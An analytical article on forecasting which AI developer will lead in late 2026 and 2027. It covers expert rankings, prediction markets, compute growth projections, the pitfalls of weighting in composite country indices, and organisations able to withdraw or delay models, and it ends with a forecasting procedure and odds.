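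In early 2026, FutureSearch forecast which laboratory would lead at the end of that year by ranking five developers on five factors. The ranks are opinions, for which the article gives one-line reasons. The last column shows the average recalculated using Epoch AI's ranking of developers by compute in use.

| Developer | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average | With Epoch AI's compute order |
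|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

FutureSearch ranked Google, SpaceXAI and Meta above OpenAI and Anthropic on compute because OpenAI and Anthropic use other companies' machines. This is close to a ranking by compute ownership, and its correlation with Epoch AI's ranking by compute use is −0.2. Correcting the compute column alone produces a three-way tie.

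The article picked Anthropic anyway, giving more weight to talent and R&D automation. If those two factors each count *w* times as much as the others, Anthropic overtakes Google once *w* is above 1.75. The pick looks good so far, as Anthropic led both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index in November. But it depended on the weights, and another forecaster could have used the same table to pick Google.

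SpaceXAI is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of compute. FutureSearch called its building programme "the story to watch" and thought the company might surpass Google in its ability to train large models. SpaceX did build quickly, but it then rented a large part of its capacity to competitors.

Prediction markets let people bet on which organisations will lead in AI. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%. In December 2025, Polymarket prices implied a 74% chance that Google would have the best AI model at the end of March and a 65% chance that it would at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*.

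These contracts settle on the text leaderboard of the voting site Arena, not on the ECI, and "best" means first place there, according to DeFi Rate, a guide to prediction markets. In March 2026, Stanford HAI listed Anthropic first on that leaderboard with 1,503, SpaceXAI second with 1,495 and Google third with 1,494. If the order was the same when the contract settled, the 74% forecast for Google has a Brier score of about 1.1, worse than the 0.5 a coin toss would have scored. One miss is weak evidence against the market, because well-calibrated 74% forecasts should be wrong about a quarter of the time, and Google was only nine points behind first place.

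By late July bettors had changed their minds. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* lists Google at 12 cents, OpenAI at 9 and SpaceXAI at 3 for the end of December. Hardly anyone was trading, though. Bets totalled about $1,400 on the Google contract and $194 on OpenAI's. Contracts for an unnamed "Company B" and "Company D" stood at 50 cents each, but Company B's had never traded, so its price was not a forecast. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet, and that public markets now handle billions of dollars a month. Little of that money seems to go to long-range questions about AI developers.

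### Projecting the leaders' compute

Projections of computing power have been more accurate than forecasts of who will lead, at least for the industry as a whole. A single developer's share is harder to project. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, in line with its earlier projection.

OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing faster, fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, as Epoch AI found. If compute follows spending and both rates hold, Anthropic catches up after

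*t* = ln(*C*_O / *C*_A) / ln(*g*_A / *g*_O) = ln(1.74 / 1.19) / ln(4 / 3) ≈ 1.3 years,

where *C* is each developer's compute at the end of 2025 and *g* is its yearly growth factor. That would be in the spring of 2027. The date is very uncertain. With OpenAI's compute at the top of its 90% interval and Anthropic's at the bottom, Anthropic would not catch up until 2029. With the reverse, it was already ahead at the end of 2025.

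The gap in research compute was much smaller, with perhaps 870,000 H100e for OpenAI and nearly 800,000 for Anthropic. By the same calculation, Anthropic would catch up in about four months, so it may have been ahead since the spring of 2026. This assumes that neither company changed how it divides its chips, and that a dollar bought each of them about as much compute as before. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals make the second assumption doubtful.

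### Adding up indicators for countries

Governments often want to know which country leads in AI, and composite rankings such as the Global AI Index and Stanford's Global Vibrancy Tool are meant to answer that with a single score. According to Stanford HAI, the Vibrancy Tool includes data on notable models by country. Such rankings typically combine this kind of data with measures of investment, research, skills, infrastructure and policy.

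These indicators have different units, so the compiler has to put them on a common scale before adding them. A common method is to give the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

The country's score is then Σ *wⱼx*′*ⱼ*, where *wⱼ* is the weight on indicator *j* and the weights add up to 1.

The choice of weights can decide the ranking. Take two indicators, the number of notable models in 2025 and the number per million people, for four places: the United States (50 models), China (30), South Korea (5) and Hong Kong (1). With rounded populations of 340 million, 1.4 billion, 52 million and 7.5 million, the scores are:

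| Weight on models per person | United States | China | South Korea | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Weighting the two indicators equally is as much a choice as any other weighting, and it puts Hong Kong second with one model and China last with 30. China falls behind Hong Kong once models per person gets more than about 40% of the weight.

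Scaling also makes each score depend on which countries are compared. Without Hong Kong, South Korea would have the fewest models and would score 0 instead of 0.08 on the total. One extreme value can also push the other scores close together. American private investment was 23 times China's in 2025, so nearly every country other than the United States would score close to 0 on that indicator.

Private investment, notable models and data-centre capacity all partly reflect the same few American companies, so a ranking that includes all three counts OpenAI's success several times. The per-person indicator is a reasonable way to show how intensively a society works on AI. But American companies hold the top places, and no weighting of national totals can show whether Anthropic or OpenAI will be the leading developer next year.

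### Organisations that can stop a model

Some organisations can change the ranking without training a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US order forced the company to withdraw it, and customers could not use it again until 1 July.

For those 19 days, the best model was not available. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed Fable 5 but named Claude Opus 4.8 as the most expensive model that people could use. *AI 173*, a commentary from that time, notes that Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on that index, so Anthropic kept first place. Anthropic did not lead on Epoch AI's ECI, where the mid-2026 edition gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Opus 4.8 a score of 158.3.

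A forecast question therefore has to state whether a withdrawn model counts. If a government made one such order a year and it lasted 19 days, the order would have about a 5% chance of covering the day the forecaster checks the result. Longer delays would matter more, and so would delays before release, such as the limits on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI accepted at the government's request. A delay is also harder for outsiders to see than a withdrawal.

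The three leading developers are American, so the US government has power over all of them. An order against one would help the other two, and a rule that slowed all three would help Chinese developers, whom the US government can influence mainly by restricting chip exports.

Cloud companies have a different kind of power, since they can refuse capacity to developers that rent from them. SpaceX can cancel Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 at 90 days' notice. Losing it would hurt Anthropic, although Anthropic has since signed other contracts. Amazon and Google have more power over Anthropic, because it has adapted its work to their chips and could not quickly move it to Nvidia's. But both have invested in Anthropic, so refusing it capacity would cost them money.

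Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs face neither risk, but their parent companies decide how many chips they get. All of them depend on TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory.

### A procedure for the next forecast

The evidence suggests using compute to decide which developers to consider, and capability scores to rank them.

A forecast can start with every developer that uses at least 500,000 H100 equivalents, a threshold that would have included all five American developers at the end of 2025. The threshold has to rise as the industry grows. It applies to estimated compute used, because counting only compute owned would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also includes any developer whose best model is no more than seven months behind the leader, which is the average Chinese lag, because the compute threshold alone would miss Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This screen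 would still miss a company such as Safe Superintelligence if it kept a strong model private.

A capability ranking should use the newest scores from more than one index and treat developers within each other's margin of error as tied. In November 2026, Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, but the order differs on other tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In September, Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics with a record score of 170, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Models with top scores may also fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)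 tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Trends in staff and spending should settle near-ties but not overturn a clear gap in capability, since none of the inputs clearly beat the no-change forecast in the back-test. Both trends currently favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Google's own supply of chips counts in its favour, though DeepMind's loss of senior researchers counts slightly against it.

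A forecast based on today's ranking should be given as odds, because the leading model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about seven times in a year. The best score is also likely to rise. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, it would go from 173 today to 187 in a year. The current leader's advantage of a few points is small compared with that rise, so nobody should be very confident that it will still lead by then.

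**List who can block.** The list won't change the odds much, but it tells the forecaster which news to watch.

The procedure might give odds like these for December 2027. They are a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably put any of them ten percentage points higher or lower.

| Developer | Chance of the highest ECI score | Who could delay or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45% | US government; Amazon, Google and SpaceX as suppliers of compute |
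| OpenAI | 35% | US government; Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as suppliers of compute |
| Google | 15% | US government; TSMC, which makes its chips |
| Anyone else | 5% | US government, directly or through limits on chip exports to China |

These odds will have a Brier score of 0.45 if Anthropic wins, 0.65 if OpenAI wins and 1.05 if Google wins. Giving each of the four rows 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. A Google win is a real possibility because the company went from seventh to third in ten weeks, so it makes sense to redo the forecast every quarter.
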